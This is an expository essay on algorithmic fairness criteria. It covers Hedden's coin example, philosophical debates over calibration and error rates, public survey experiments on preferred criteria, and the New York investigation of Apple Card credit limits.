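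One might object that a forecast about a coin can't be unfair because nothing depends on it. Hedden replies that we could add prizes and penalties that depend on the forecast and the flip. Some people would then lose out through bad luck, but nobody would be worse off because of how the predictor treated their room.

### Hedden's conclusion about calibration

Hedden concludes that no statistical criterion, except perhaps calibration within groups, is a necessary condition for a predictive algorithm to be fair. He uses "unfairness" to mean unfairness to individuals because of their group membership. He also rejects the compromise view that unequal error rates are always somewhat unfair but sometimes worth accepting. If the coin predictor is perfectly fair, its unequal error rates do not make it even slightly unfair.

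The "perhaps" matters because the example gives no support to calibration. It couldn't have counted against calibration either, since a score copied from a true label is always calibrated. Hedden argues for calibration separately. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance for one group and a 50% chance for another, the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He notes that this argument may support only the looser version of calibration that Chouldechova uses. He doesn't think calibration is enough to make a predictor fair. He also allows that violating the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness, for instance a sign that the predictions have a hidden dependence on group membership.

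Calibration can require scoring people by their group. Hedden imagines that the coins have no labels and that people know only that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. Calibrating the scores then requires basing them on the room. Hedden is inclined to accept this rather than give up calibration. If the groups were races, this would mean scoring people by race, which many people would consider more clearly unfair than a miscalibrated score.

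### Past injustice and biased records

Chance distributed the coins and the rooms, but race and sex affect what happens to people. Hedden acknowledges this and offers a second version of the example. In it, a calibrated predictor assesses a real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, for people whose circumstances partly result from injustice. These people are assigned to the two rooms at random. The predictor may again violate every criterion except calibration without being unfair to anyone because of their room, so the argument does not depend on coins. But the injustice in this version is unrelated to the rooms, whereas discrimination may have left one racial group poorer than another, and a bank's model may then count low income against members of the poorer group.

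Hedden needs only one case, even an artificial one, in which a fair algorithm violates a criterion to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness in general. His critics can still make a narrower claim about groups that have suffered injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and a developer could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The coin example does not refute this view, since neither room is disadvantaged and no improvement is possible. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that a bank may compound the original injustice when it relies on accurate data about the effects of discrimination. She argues that this gives the bank a moral reason not to rely on the data, though other reasons can outweigh it.

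Hedden can answer that these wrongs lie in society or in the bank's decision rather than in the prediction. He accepts that there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon even a fair predictor when nobody can repair the harm elsewhere. So he and his critics may recommend the same change but disagree about whether the predictor was unfair.

Biased records are a different problem. Suppose a clerk records every heads in room B but only half of those in room A. People with coins marked 0.6 will then seem to get heads 60% of the time in room B and 30% in room A. A predictor that learns from these records will give them scores of 0.6 and 0.3. It will pass any calibration test that uses the same records, even though it is badly miscalibrated against the actual flips.

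The philosopher Robert Long raises this problem about COMPAS in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). Since the COMPAS records count arrests, uneven policing could leave a score calibrated for arrests but miscalibrated for crimes. Such a score would fail Hedden's favoured criterion, but nobody has the data to test for this. Equal error rates don't solve the problem, because analysts have to calculate them from the same arrest records.

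### Predicting people from other people

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's conclusion about the coins but deny that it applies to most of the systems people argue about. A coin's bias can be measured by flipping it a thousand times, but a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant, so the developers of COMPAS had to estimate his risk from what similar people did.

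Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. They compare two ways of setting a driver's insurance premium, one based only on her own driving and the other on the accidents of people who share her age or sex. The second makes her pay for other people's accidents, which conflicts with a right to be treated as an individual. The right is not absolute, and an emergency doctor may use statistics about a patient's group if that improves the patient's chance of survival. But predictions based on other people need a justification, and part of it might be that the harm from mistakes is spread proportionately across groups, perhaps through equalized odds. They claim only that Hedden has not ruled out this possibility.

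The second version of Hedden's example is a good answer to Viganò and colleagues, because its predictor may learn from other people's records. Everyone in both rooms can then complain about being judged by what others did. But nobody has this complaint because of which room they are in, and equalizing the rooms' error rates would not address it. Viganò and colleagues would need a further reason why balancing errors between groups makes up for a wrong done to each individual.

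Another difference between coins and people is harder for Hedden to set aside. Before the flip, nothing distinguishes a person whose 0.6 coin will land tails from one whose 0.6 coin will land heads. But some loan applicants with the same score may already be careful with money, and the bank lacks the evidence to identify them. The philosopher David Gray Grant, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, calls one form of this problem "evidentiary unfairness". Reliable people from poor neighbourhoods struggle to show that they are reliable, because their records look like those of people who default. Hedden could reply that the bank should look for better evidence. Until it finds some, equalizing the error rates would mean treating applicants differently when the bank has the same reason to trust them.

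### Who bears the cost of mistakes

Another defence of error rates appeals to the harm that mistakes do. A court that is more willing to risk jailing harmless Black defendants than harmless white ones gives the same mistake a different weight depending on race. Hellman argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives can be a sign of this, but only a sign, because the ratio also depends on base rates. Hedden's coin example is consistent with her claim, and it shows that the sign can mislead even when base rates are equal. In room A the false positive rate is three times the false negative rate, and in room B the two are the same, even though the predictor uses a threshold of 0.5 in both.

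Long thinks that the cost of mistakes should determine the threshold for a decision. In a simplified version of his calculation, correct decisions cost nothing, detaining a harmless person does an amount of harm $c_{FP}$, and releasing someone who reoffends does harm $c_{FN}$. For a defendant with risk $p$, detention has an expected harm of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and release an expected harm of $p\,c_{FN}$. Detention is the less harmful choice only if

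$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If a needless detention is four times as bad as a mistaken release, the threshold is 80%. If it is nine times as bad for members of one group, their threshold should be 90%. Long believes that detention before trial may well be worse for Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for them. But the formula for the threshold does not include the base rate, so a court that adjusts its thresholds to equalize false positive rates is responding to the wrong quantity. Long imagines a programme that uses COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of arrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black people than for white people, so fewer Black people would get the money.

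Long also argues that a false positive rate does not measure the risk that any individual runs. In Long's example, a teacher grades papers that deserve either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 A papers and 10 B papers, while section 2 has 10 A papers and 20 B papers. The teacher gives out 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. The false positive rate, the share of A papers that wrongly get a B, is therefore 10% in section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% in section 2 (4 of 10). Filbert, who wrote one of those four papers, complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that the teacher would have graded Filbert the same way in section 1, so he has no reason to wish he had been there and can complain only about the mistake.

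This reply assumes that the teacher ignores which section a paper comes from. A teacher who gave doubtful papers from section 2 a B because that section is weaker could produce the same numbers, and Filbert would then have good reason to want to move. We cannot tell which kind of teacher he had from the false positive rates or from the fact that the Bs are equally reliable in both sections.

### Doubts about calibration

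Long treats a miscalibrated score as an unequal threshold. If a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants, a judge who detains everyone with an 8 unknowingly applies a lower standard to Black defendants. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that a judge who knows about the difference has an incentive to take group membership into account.

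The philosopher Lily Hu doubts that calibration can guarantee that scores mean the same thing. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), she imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, so it is unclear which figure gives Emily's risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every definable group. Hedden's example avoids the problem because each label gives a person's own chance.

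Hedden could reply that he considers calibration at most necessary for fairness. A score that means different things for Black and white defendants would be objectionable even if calibration by race told Emily little about her own risk. Hu also objects that no statistic can show that a person's score is wrong because of her race rather than because of some other group she belongs to. Hu leaves open whether calibration has some other justification.

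Other philosophers deny that calibration is necessary for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that we do not usually consider a hiring process unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and sees no reason to judge algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case where miscalibration is unfair and another where it isn't, depending on how the predictions affect people's welfare. Hedden could accept either conclusion without giving up his argument against the other ten criteria.

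### Changing the criteria or the decision

Some philosophers have tried to remove the conflict by revising the criteria. Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, applies equalized odds and predictive parity to matched people, who are alike in the relevant respects but belong to different groups. If the matched people also have similar base rates, both criteria can hold. Hedden need not object to this, because no coin in room A has the same label as a coin in room B. His example therefore contains no matched pairs, and if it did, both members of each pair would get the same score. By revising the criteria, Beigang in effect concedes that the original versions compare the wrong people. But the revised criteria are hard to apply to race. If having a lower income is part of what it is to belong to a subordinated race, then matching Black and white applicants by income removes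 some of the disadvantage that the Black applicants are complaining about.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration instead. Their condition, Spanning, requires only that each group's base rate lie between its lowest and highest scores. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and in both groups people with the outcome have an average score of 70% and people without it have an average score of 30%. The balance conditions hold, and so does Spanning if the scores in each group run from 20% to 80%. But the second group's average score is 46%, six points above its base rate. Hedden could object that Spanning permits the kind of distortion that makes miscalibration seem unfair.

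Ben Green would rather change what institutions do with predictions. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), he treats the conflict as a real dilemma for anyone who hopes to promote equality with algorithms, and looks for ways to use algorithms that avoid the dilemma. For example, if a county used risk scores to offer defendants help getting to court instead of jailing them, a false positive would do little harm. Hedden makes a similar recommendation by analogy with a rush-hour driving charge, which reduces traffic but burdens poorer commuters. A government could keep the charge simple and cut taxes for low earners instead of adding exemptions. He admits that this may be politically impossible, and that a company selling a risk score has no power over taxes or bail law.

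Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that it is useful to ask whether an algorithm is fair, because its statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes". He would assess a system within the organization and political setting where it is used. Hedden still thinks it is worth asking whether a prediction is fair, but he agrees that the answer does not settle whether anyone should use the prediction.

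### What the proofs show if Hedden is right

If Hedden is right, the impossibility proofs are still correct, but they matter much less morally because they don't show that we must choose between two kinds of unfairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) similarly interprets the theorems as conflicts between flawed criteria rather than as limits on fairness itself. This view has not become standard, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents the incompatibility as perhaps one of the field's most crucial foundational results.

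Calibration cannot replace the rejected criteria as a test of fairness, as a small change to the coin example shows. Suppose ten people in room B have coins marked 0.75 and ten have coins marked 0.25. The predictor reads the labels in room A, but in room B it uses only a weak clue, such as how worn the coin looks. It gives a score of 0.6 to ten people in room B, seven with 0.75 coins and three with 0.25 coins, and 0.4 to the other ten. On average, six of the first ten and four of the second ten will get heads, so the scores are calibrated and every figure in the table stays the same. But the predictor is unfair to the people in room B because it ignores their coins' labels, which are the best evidence about them, while using the labels in room A.

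Someone who saw only the table could not tell the two predictors apart. We can call Hedden's predictor fair because he has told us what information it does and doesn't use. To judge a bank's model the same way, an applicant or auditor would need to know which information it uses, whether it uses that information the same way for everyone, and why the bank set its threshold where it did.

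## Which fairness criterion people choose in survey experiments

The impossibility proofs don't settle which criterion to give up, and philosophers disagree about whether most of the criteria measure fairness at all. Several groups of researchers have instead asked members of the public which criterion they would choose. So far, the most popular criterion has varied from one experiment to the next. If most people chose the same one, a court or a bank would at least know what the people it decides about expect.

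### Inferring a criterion from choices

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to find out which fairness criterion people hold without asking them to name one. They recruited 100 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk for each of two scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, their sex, whether they actually reoffended or had cancer, and what two equally accurate algorithms had predicted for them. The worker had to say which algorithm was more discriminatory, and why. A program chose up to 20 questions for each worker, one at a time, from a pool of 9,262.

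The program started by giving a 25% probability to each of four criteria that a worker might hold: statistical parity (which the researchers call demographic parity), equal accuracy, predictive parity and equal false negative rates. For each criterion, it calculated how unequally each algorithm treated the groups, and it modeled a worker who held that criterion as likely, but not certain, to pick the more unequal algorithm.

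Suppose that on one question, someone who believes in statistical parity would pick algorithm 1 with probability 0.7, someone who believes in equal false negative rates with probability 0.3, and someone who believes in either of the other two criteria with probability 0.5. If the worker picks algorithm 1, the program multiplies each criterion's starting 25% by the matching probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Statistical parity rises to 35%, equal false negative rates fall to 15%, and the other two stay at 25%.

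The program chose the question whose answer was likely to concentrate the probabilities most. If $p_i$ is the current probability of criterion $i$ and $p_i(a)$ is its probability after answer $a$, the program picked the question with the highest value of

$$\sum_a P(a)\sum_i p_i(a)^2-\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

In the example, the sum of squares rises from 0.25 before the question to 0.27 after either answer, so the question has a value of 0.02. A question has a value of zero if believers in all four criteria would give the same answer. In simulations, about 20 questions chosen this way were enough to identify a criterion, compared with at least 600 chosen at random.

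The researchers matched a worker to a criterion if its final probability was above 80%. In the crime scenario, 80% of workers were matched to statistical parity, as were 73% in the cancer scenario. No other criterion was matched to more than 4% of workers, and the remaining workers were matched to none. In the crime scenario, the share matched to statistical parity was similar for men and women and for liberals and conservatives.

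This is surprising, because statistical parity ignores who actually reoffends or has cancer, which the workers could see. A typical explanation was that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend". Such a pattern is also the easiest to spot among ten colour-coded people. To check whether this mattered, Srivastava and colleagues gave 20 workers per scenario a menu that calculated every measure. Statistical parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 workers in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario.

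A bigger limitation is that the method can find only criteria on its list of candidates. A worker who judges by something else will either match none of them or appear to apply the nearest one inconsistently. The original list did not include equal false positive rates, which were central to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. The researchers added that criterion only in a later run, with 50 workers per scenario, and removed statistical parity from the list. In the crime scenario of that run, 32% of workers matched equal false positive rates, 18% matched equal false negative rates, and half matched nothing. Nobody matched predictive parity, the criterion that Northpointe had relied on.

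### Choosing between two imperfect models

Survey respondents did not favor statistical parity over equal false positive rates when researchers compared the two directly. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, told 502 Mechanical Turk workers that a city was considering a model to decide on bail for people charged with non-violent crimes. Each worker saw bar charts comparing two models on two of four properties: accuracy, the false positive rate (here, the share denied bail among people who would show up for trial), the share granted bail (which statistical parity equalizes), and whether the model used race. One model treated Black and white defendants equally on the first property but not the second, and the other did the reverse. The four properties made six pairs, and each pair came in two versions,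 depending on which race the unequal figures disadvantaged, so about 40 people saw each version.

In one pair of models, the first had a false positive rate of 35% for both races, but was 79% accurate for one and 53% accurate for the other. The second was 61% accurate for both, but had false positive rates of 45% and 24%. When the unequal figures disadvantaged white defendants, 54% of workers preferred the model with equal false positive rates and 15% preferred the one with equal accuracy. When they disadvantaged Black defendants, the shares were 57% and 18%. The rest were unsure.

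Workers also preferred equal false positive rates over equal shares of Black and white defendants being granted bail, by 47% to 16%, when white defendants were at a disadvantage. When Black defendants were at a disadvantage, workers did not significantly prefer either model. In nine of the twelve versions, workers had no significant preference, and at least 24% favoured each model.

Harrison and colleagues suggest that the preference for equal false positive rates over equal accuracy may explain some of the controversy about COMPAS. However, a model can satisfy both criteria. If, in every group, it is wrong about 30% of the people who would return to court and 30% of those who would not, then every group has a false positive rate of 30% and an accuracy of 70%, whatever the base rates. The impossibility proofs concern a different conflict, between equal error rates and predictive parity or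 calibration, which this experiment did not test.

The workers also treated fairness as more than a lack of bias. Of all participants, 39% rated at least one model as at most somewhat biased but also at most somewhat fair. One of them accepted that a model with a 35% false positive rate for both races was unbiased, but still objected to so many mistakes. In eight of the twelve versions, workers significantly preferred a human judge to either model, by majorities of 58% to 81%. Their most common reason was that a judge can consider each case individually. Comparing error rates between groups cannot address that concern.

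### When the decision affects the respondent

The people in these experiments had nothing at stake. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) described a fictitious algorithm that decided which Mechanical Turk workers would get a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to tasks that often pay better. Some of the 579 workers saw a table in which the algorithm's error rate was between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group. Others saw large differences, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The workers had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could submit their IDs and be told whether the algorithm had passed or failed them. The result was actually random, which the researchers disclosed at the end.

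Workers whom the algorithm failed rated its fairness 1.03 points lower on a seven-point scale, while unequal error rates lowered ratings by 0.40. For workers who had expected to fail, the researchers' regression predicts a rating of 3.9 for an algorithm that passed them but had unequal error rates, and 3.2 for one that failed them but had equal error rates. Psychologists call this the effect of outcome favourability and had already found it in reactions to human decision-makers. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 209 litigants in which those who received favourable rulings thought court officials were fairer.

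Self-interest may be only part of the explanation. Of the 579 workers, 426 had expected to pass, and a confident worker who fails has some evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. But workers who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they failed. The effect of failing is hard to compare in size with the effect of the gap in error rates, because a larger gap might have mattered more.

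The description of how the algorithm was developed affected ratings mainly when error rates were unequal. Workers then judged the algorithm more harshly if they were told that an outside company had built it or that the organization had published details of how it worked. Favourable outcomes also raised ratings, which is a problem for any institution that uses feedback to measure fairness. A bank that surveyed its applicants could improve its ratings by approving more of them, even if its error rates stayed just as unequal.

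### Choosing with and without guidance

One possible reason for the lack of agreement is that people have never had to think about these measures. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested whether ethical guidance changes which measure people choose. The participants, 109 science and engineering students in Zurich with an average age of 23, read about an American employment agency that gives job coaching to people if a model predicts they will find work afterwards. They saw tables of the model's correct and incorrect predictions for Black and white job seekers, and answered questions to check that they understood the two kinds of error.

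Of these students, 54 simply chose one of four criteria, which had neutral labels such as "Criterion 1". Three were equal accuracy, statistical parity and equal opportunity (here, an equal chance of a place for Black and white job seekers who would find a job after coaching). The researchers constructed the fourth for the experiment. It compared the share of all job seekers in each group who both got a place and found a job.

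The other 55 students reached a criterion by answering two questions. The first asked who benefits: everyone who gets coaching, only those who get coaching and then find a job, or everyone the model classifies correctly. The second asked whether fairness requires equal average benefits among all job seekers, or only among those who would find a job. The researchers offered the cost of unsuccessful coaching as a possible reason for the narrower comparison. Each of the six combinations of answers led to one of the four criteria. The reported choices work out as follows:

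| Criterion | Chosen without guidance (54 students) | Chosen with guidance (55 students) | Combinations of answers leading to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal accuracy** | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| **Statistical parity** | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| **Equal opportunity** | 17 | 31 | 3 |
| **Equal share coached and employed** | 4 | 10 | 1 |

Kandul and colleagues emphasize the last row because they think this criterion fits best with comparing average benefits. They report a highly significant increase, with a z-score of 3.28, but the counts give a z-score of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The rise in equal opportunity is larger, but three of the six combinations lead to it, so random answers would have put about 27 or 28 of the 55 students there. The researchers found no significant difference between the answers to either question and an even split. The guidance changed which criteria resulted most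 often, but this may reflect how the questions were arranged rather than a moral view that the students reached by thinking about them.

After choosing a criterion, the students calculated it for both races and rated the fairness of the agency's decisions, which were the same for every student. Those who had chosen accuracy found a gap of five percentage points (77% against 72%) and gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7. Those who had chosen the share coached and employed found a gap of 23 points (69% against 46%) and gave an average rating of 2.5. These two criteria are the safest to compare because the paper's percentages for the other two are inconsistent with each other. The students picked their own criteria, so those who chose accuracy may have been more lenient to begin with. Even so, an agency might make its decisions seem fairer by publishing the measure with the smallest gap.

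About 65% of the students given no guidance expected the criterion they chose to be the most popular. People may therefore not realize how many others disagree with them about fairness criteria.

It may also be a mistake to look for a single criterion. *I think this is fair* (2025) describes a study in which people could choose different measures for different features of loan applicants, or write their own rule. One participant wanted consistent treatment of people with similar credit histories, equal opportunity for foreign workers, a form of statistical parity for men and women, and a custom rule for the purpose of the loan. Overall, participants chose counterfactual fairness 31 times. This criterion requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. Participants wrote 28 custom rules, and chose equal opportunity 20 times and equalized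 odds only 10 times. The other experiments did not offer the two most popular options, counterfactual fairness and custom rules.

### Differences that seem legitimate

Most of these experiments told people that groups differed but not why. The reason matters because error rates can differ even when a decision-maker applies the same rule to everyone, as in Hedden's example of two rooms of coins. Statisticians call this infra-marginality because an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the decision threshold, or margin.

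Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested whether people accept such differences. Their 85 participants, mostly from technical backgrounds, rated systems for detecting cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on data from Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. There was three times as much training data for Race A. The participants rated three possible final systems from 1, most unfair, to 7, most fair:

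- one that was 88% accurate for both races;
- one that was 83% accurate for both;
- one that was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

The researchers varied the accuracy of the separate models and the amount of data for each race across 28 questions. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants gave higher ratings to systems that treated the races equally. When participants had no information about the separate models, they gave the highest ratings to equality at the higher level. But when the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the difference had the highest average rating. Its lead over the system that averaged the two was statistically significant, while its lead over equality at the higher level was weaker and not significant in every version.

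Participants' choices also depended on which race had more data. When that race also had the more accurate model, none of the three systems was significantly more popular than the others. When it had the less accurate model, participants more clearly favoured keeping the difference in accuracy. Tong and colleagues interpret this as participants judging why accuracy differed. A shortage of data for one race suggests a flaw that the developer should fix, but lower accuracy despite plentiful data suggests that cancer is harder to predict in that group.

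This interpretation is plausible, but the survey did not ask for reasons. A system with 88% accuracy for both races would give patients of Race B more correct diagnoses than the unequal system without harming anyone in Race A, so it is odd that participants did not think it fairer. They may have doubted that such a system was possible or, as Tong and colleagues suggest, used the accuracy of the separate models as a reference point. Participants also never saw the cancer rates. The researchers expected these to be confusing and used accuracy as a stand-in for differences between the groups.

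### Why the results disagree

Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, Harrison and colleagues asked which one people would rather use, and Tong and colleagues asked for ratings of fairness. The answers to these questions can differ, as they did for the workers who found a model unbiased but unfair. The presentation also differed. Workers who saw ten individuals had to notice error rates themselves, while those who saw bar charts could read them off. Harrison and colleagues think this may explain why they did not find the preference for statistical parity that Srivastava and colleagues found.

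The experiments also differed in whether participants had to give up accuracy for equality. In each question from Srivastava and colleagues, the two algorithms were equally accurate, so workers did not have to. In a separate survey, they offered three algorithms. One was 89% accurate for women and 99% for men, another 90% and 92%, and a third 86% for both. More people chose overall accuracy when mistakes could shorten a patient's life by years than when they prolonged a case of flu. The equal algorithm was less accurate for both women and men than either alternative, so someone who rejects it may still object to inequality that doesn't improve accuracy for both groups.

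Some participants may not have understood the measures. In the bail experiment, 77% of workers had no experience with machine learning, though most could interpret the charts correctly. Harrison and colleagues left out equalized odds because it was too hard to explain briefly, so a criterion can look unpopular in these studies partly because researchers rarely offer it. Studies that did offer equalized odds had mixed results. It was unpopular in *I think this is fair*, but *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?* (Haider, Clifton and Yin, 2024) cites a study by Cheng and others in which people with expertise in child welfare preferred it for predicting maltreatment. Kandul and colleagues cite a hiring experiment by Sengewald and others in which participants found both equal opportunity and equalized odds fairer than statistical parity.

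The samples were also narrow. In the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, 74% of the workers were liberal, compared with 33% of Americans. The students in Zurich were judging a foreign country's treatment of race, and most people in the cancer study knew something about machine learning. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) links people's political views and personal experience to their opinions about which information a bail algorithm should be allowed to use. People with different views and experience might therefore also prefer different fairness criteria.

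Haider and colleagues found little support for another possible explanation, the subject of the decision. They expected people to want equality in whichever mistake was most harmful in a given setting. Their 213 participants, about half of them white, compared models for intensive care, access to medical devices and detecting rental fraud. The participants recognized that different mistakes were serious in different settings, but their preferred criterion did not change significantly. The test was not ideal, because the criteria measured mistakes as a share of the people flagged or of the people not flagged. Someone who worries about innocent renters losing their homes might care more about the false positive rate, which is the share of all innocent renters who are flagged.

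### No stable criterion, or one that depends on causes

People may have no settled criterion and construct an answer from whatever the researchers show them. The effects of layout and guidance support this, as do the workers who matched no criterion. Alternatively, people may have a consistent standard that concerns why a difference exists rather than how large it is. They would then accept unequal error rates that result from a harder prediction task but reject the same rates if they result from missing data or prejudice. The cancer experiment supports this view, as do some comments in the bail experiment, where a few workers took unequal results as proof that a model was secretly using race. Lindermayr and colleagues propose a similar idea, that people judge a system by their own picture of how it works, but have not yet tested it.

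The evidence is not yet enough to choose between these conclusions. Most of the evidence for instability compares different people in different experiments, which cannot show that any one person would change their mind. The cancer experiment asked the same people many questions, but it could not measure instability well because the researchers excluded people who answered repeated questions inconsistently. Of the 194 people who finished the survey, 109 failed this or another quality check. A better test would show each person the same error rates several times, changing only the layout in some cases and only the stated cause in others. If answers changed with the layout, people would lack a stable criterion, but if they changed only with the cause, people would have a criterion that the standard list leaves out.

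Even a stable public preference would not show which criterion is right. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this research is presented as descriptive but rests on an unstated assumption that people are good judges of what is fair. The experiment with the Masters qualification gives a reason to doubt that assumption, since a random pass or fail changed people's judgements more than unequal error rates did. Surveys can still help predict which systems people will reject. But if people's judgements depend on what causes the differences in error rates, a survey that shows only the rates will predict rejection poorly, because respondents have to guess the causes.

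## Apple Card: credit limits that passed a discrimination test and were still called unfair

Apple launched the Apple Card in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs, which decided on applications and set credit limits. Customers could apply on an iPhone and start spending within minutes. The people who complained about the card that November had to guess why the limits differed. They knew the limits of a few married couples, but not how the bank had set them or how women and men fared overall.

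### Twenty times his wife's limit

On 7 November David Heinemeier Hansson, a Danish software developer, began tweeting about the card. His credit limit was 20 times his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own most of their property in common. Telford (2019), in *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs*, reported that she had the higher credit score and that the bank had refused to raise her limit. Customer service staff repeatedly told the couple that there was no discrimination, and cited the algorithm. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), Hansson also complained that an agent could not explain the algorithm or the difference in limits.

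Dozens of people told similar stories. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, wrote that his limit was 10 times his wife's even though they had no separate accounts or assets. On 9 November Linda Lacewell, who ran the New York department, announced an investigation. Goldman Sachs replied the next day that it assessed each person's own income and creditworthiness and did not consider gender.

Within days, the bank reviewed both couples' files and raised the two women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms. Hansson said this did not address the root of the problem. "It's not a gender-discrimination intent but it is a gender-discrimination outcome," he told Bloomberg, as quoted by Banking Dive.

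### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the regression

American discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a forbidden characteristic, such as sex, in a decision. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral leads to unequal outcomes for a protected group. Under the official interpretation of federal credit law at the time, quoted in Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, a lender could defend such a policy if it met a legitimate business need that a policy with less unequal outcomes could not reasonably have met as well.

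The New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records and found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that the bank judged women and men by different standards. Its examiners also tested for disparate impact by running a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the card's launch to the first complaints.

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic when the others stay the same. The department did not publish its equation, but a simple one for credit limits would be

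$$\text{limit} = a + b_1(\text{credit score}) + b_2(\text{income}) + b_3(\text{debts}) + g\,(\text{woman}) + \text{error},$$

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The number $g$ is then the average difference between the limits of women and men who have the same score, income and debts. If $g$ were minus \$500, women would be getting \$500 less than men with equivalent finances. If it were close to zero, the regression would give no sign that sex made a difference.

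The department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It did not publish the list of characteristics or the size of any remaining gap. Lenders generally may not ask card applicants their sex, and the report doesn't explain how the examiners knew which applicants were women. If they inferred sex from first names, their mistakes would have made any gap look smaller.

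### What equal treatment of equal records leaves out

The department compared only people with similar credit records, whereas statistical parity and equalized odds compare whole groups or everyone with the same outcome. Suppose a bank gives a high limit to everyone with a long credit history and a low limit to everyone else. Of 100 men, 70 have a long history, but of 100 women, only 40 do. Among both sexes, 90% of people with a long history and 60% of people with a short one would repay if they had a high limit:

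| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **High limit, among those with a long history** | 40 of 40 | 70 of 70 |
| **High limit, among those with a short history** | 0 of 60 | 0 of 30 |
| **High limit, among everyone** | 40 of 100 (40%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| **Low limit, among those who would repay (false positive rate)** | 36 of 72 (50%) | 18 of 81 (22%) |
| **High limit, among those who would not repay (false negative rate)** | 4 of 28 (14%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |

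This bank would pass a test like the department's, because women and men with the same history always get the same limit. But it violates statistical parity. It also violates equalized odds, because it gives a low limit to half of the reliable women and fewer than a quarter of the reliable men. On Hedden's view, these error rates do not make the bank unfair, since the length of a history means the same thing for both sexes.

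The regression was more practical than a test of equalized odds because it needed only the applications and the bank's decisions. To check equalized odds, the examiners would have needed to know who would repay, and the card was only three months old when the complaints began.

For the same reason, the regression can't detect bias in the credit records themselves. Suppose that 80% of the women with short histories would repay, rather than 60%, because many of them have paid household bills for years from accounts in their husbands' names. The bank would then underrate these women, and a short history would no longer predict the same repayment rate for both sexes. But the regression would give the same result, because the limits would still depend only on credit history.

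Something like this may happen in practice. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Telford, thinks that women are better credit risks than men with the same income and other characteristics. If that is true of Apple Card applicants, giving equal limits to women and men with equal records treats the women as riskier than they are. The bank could not lawfully correct this by including sex in its model. Hedden's example of the unlabelled coins has the same difficulty, because its scores can be calibrated only by using group membership.

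The New York State Department of Financial Services described several ways credit scores can carry bias. If a mortgage is in one spouse's name, the other does not build a credit history by helping to pay it. Someone who uses a spouse's card as an authorized user may also end up with a weaker record than someone with their own account. Payday lenders often report unpaid loans but not repaid ones, so repaying them does not help a borrower's score. Banks also test new models on past lending data, which may reflect earlier discrimination. The department considered it lawful to use such records but thought both credit scoring and the law needed modernizing.

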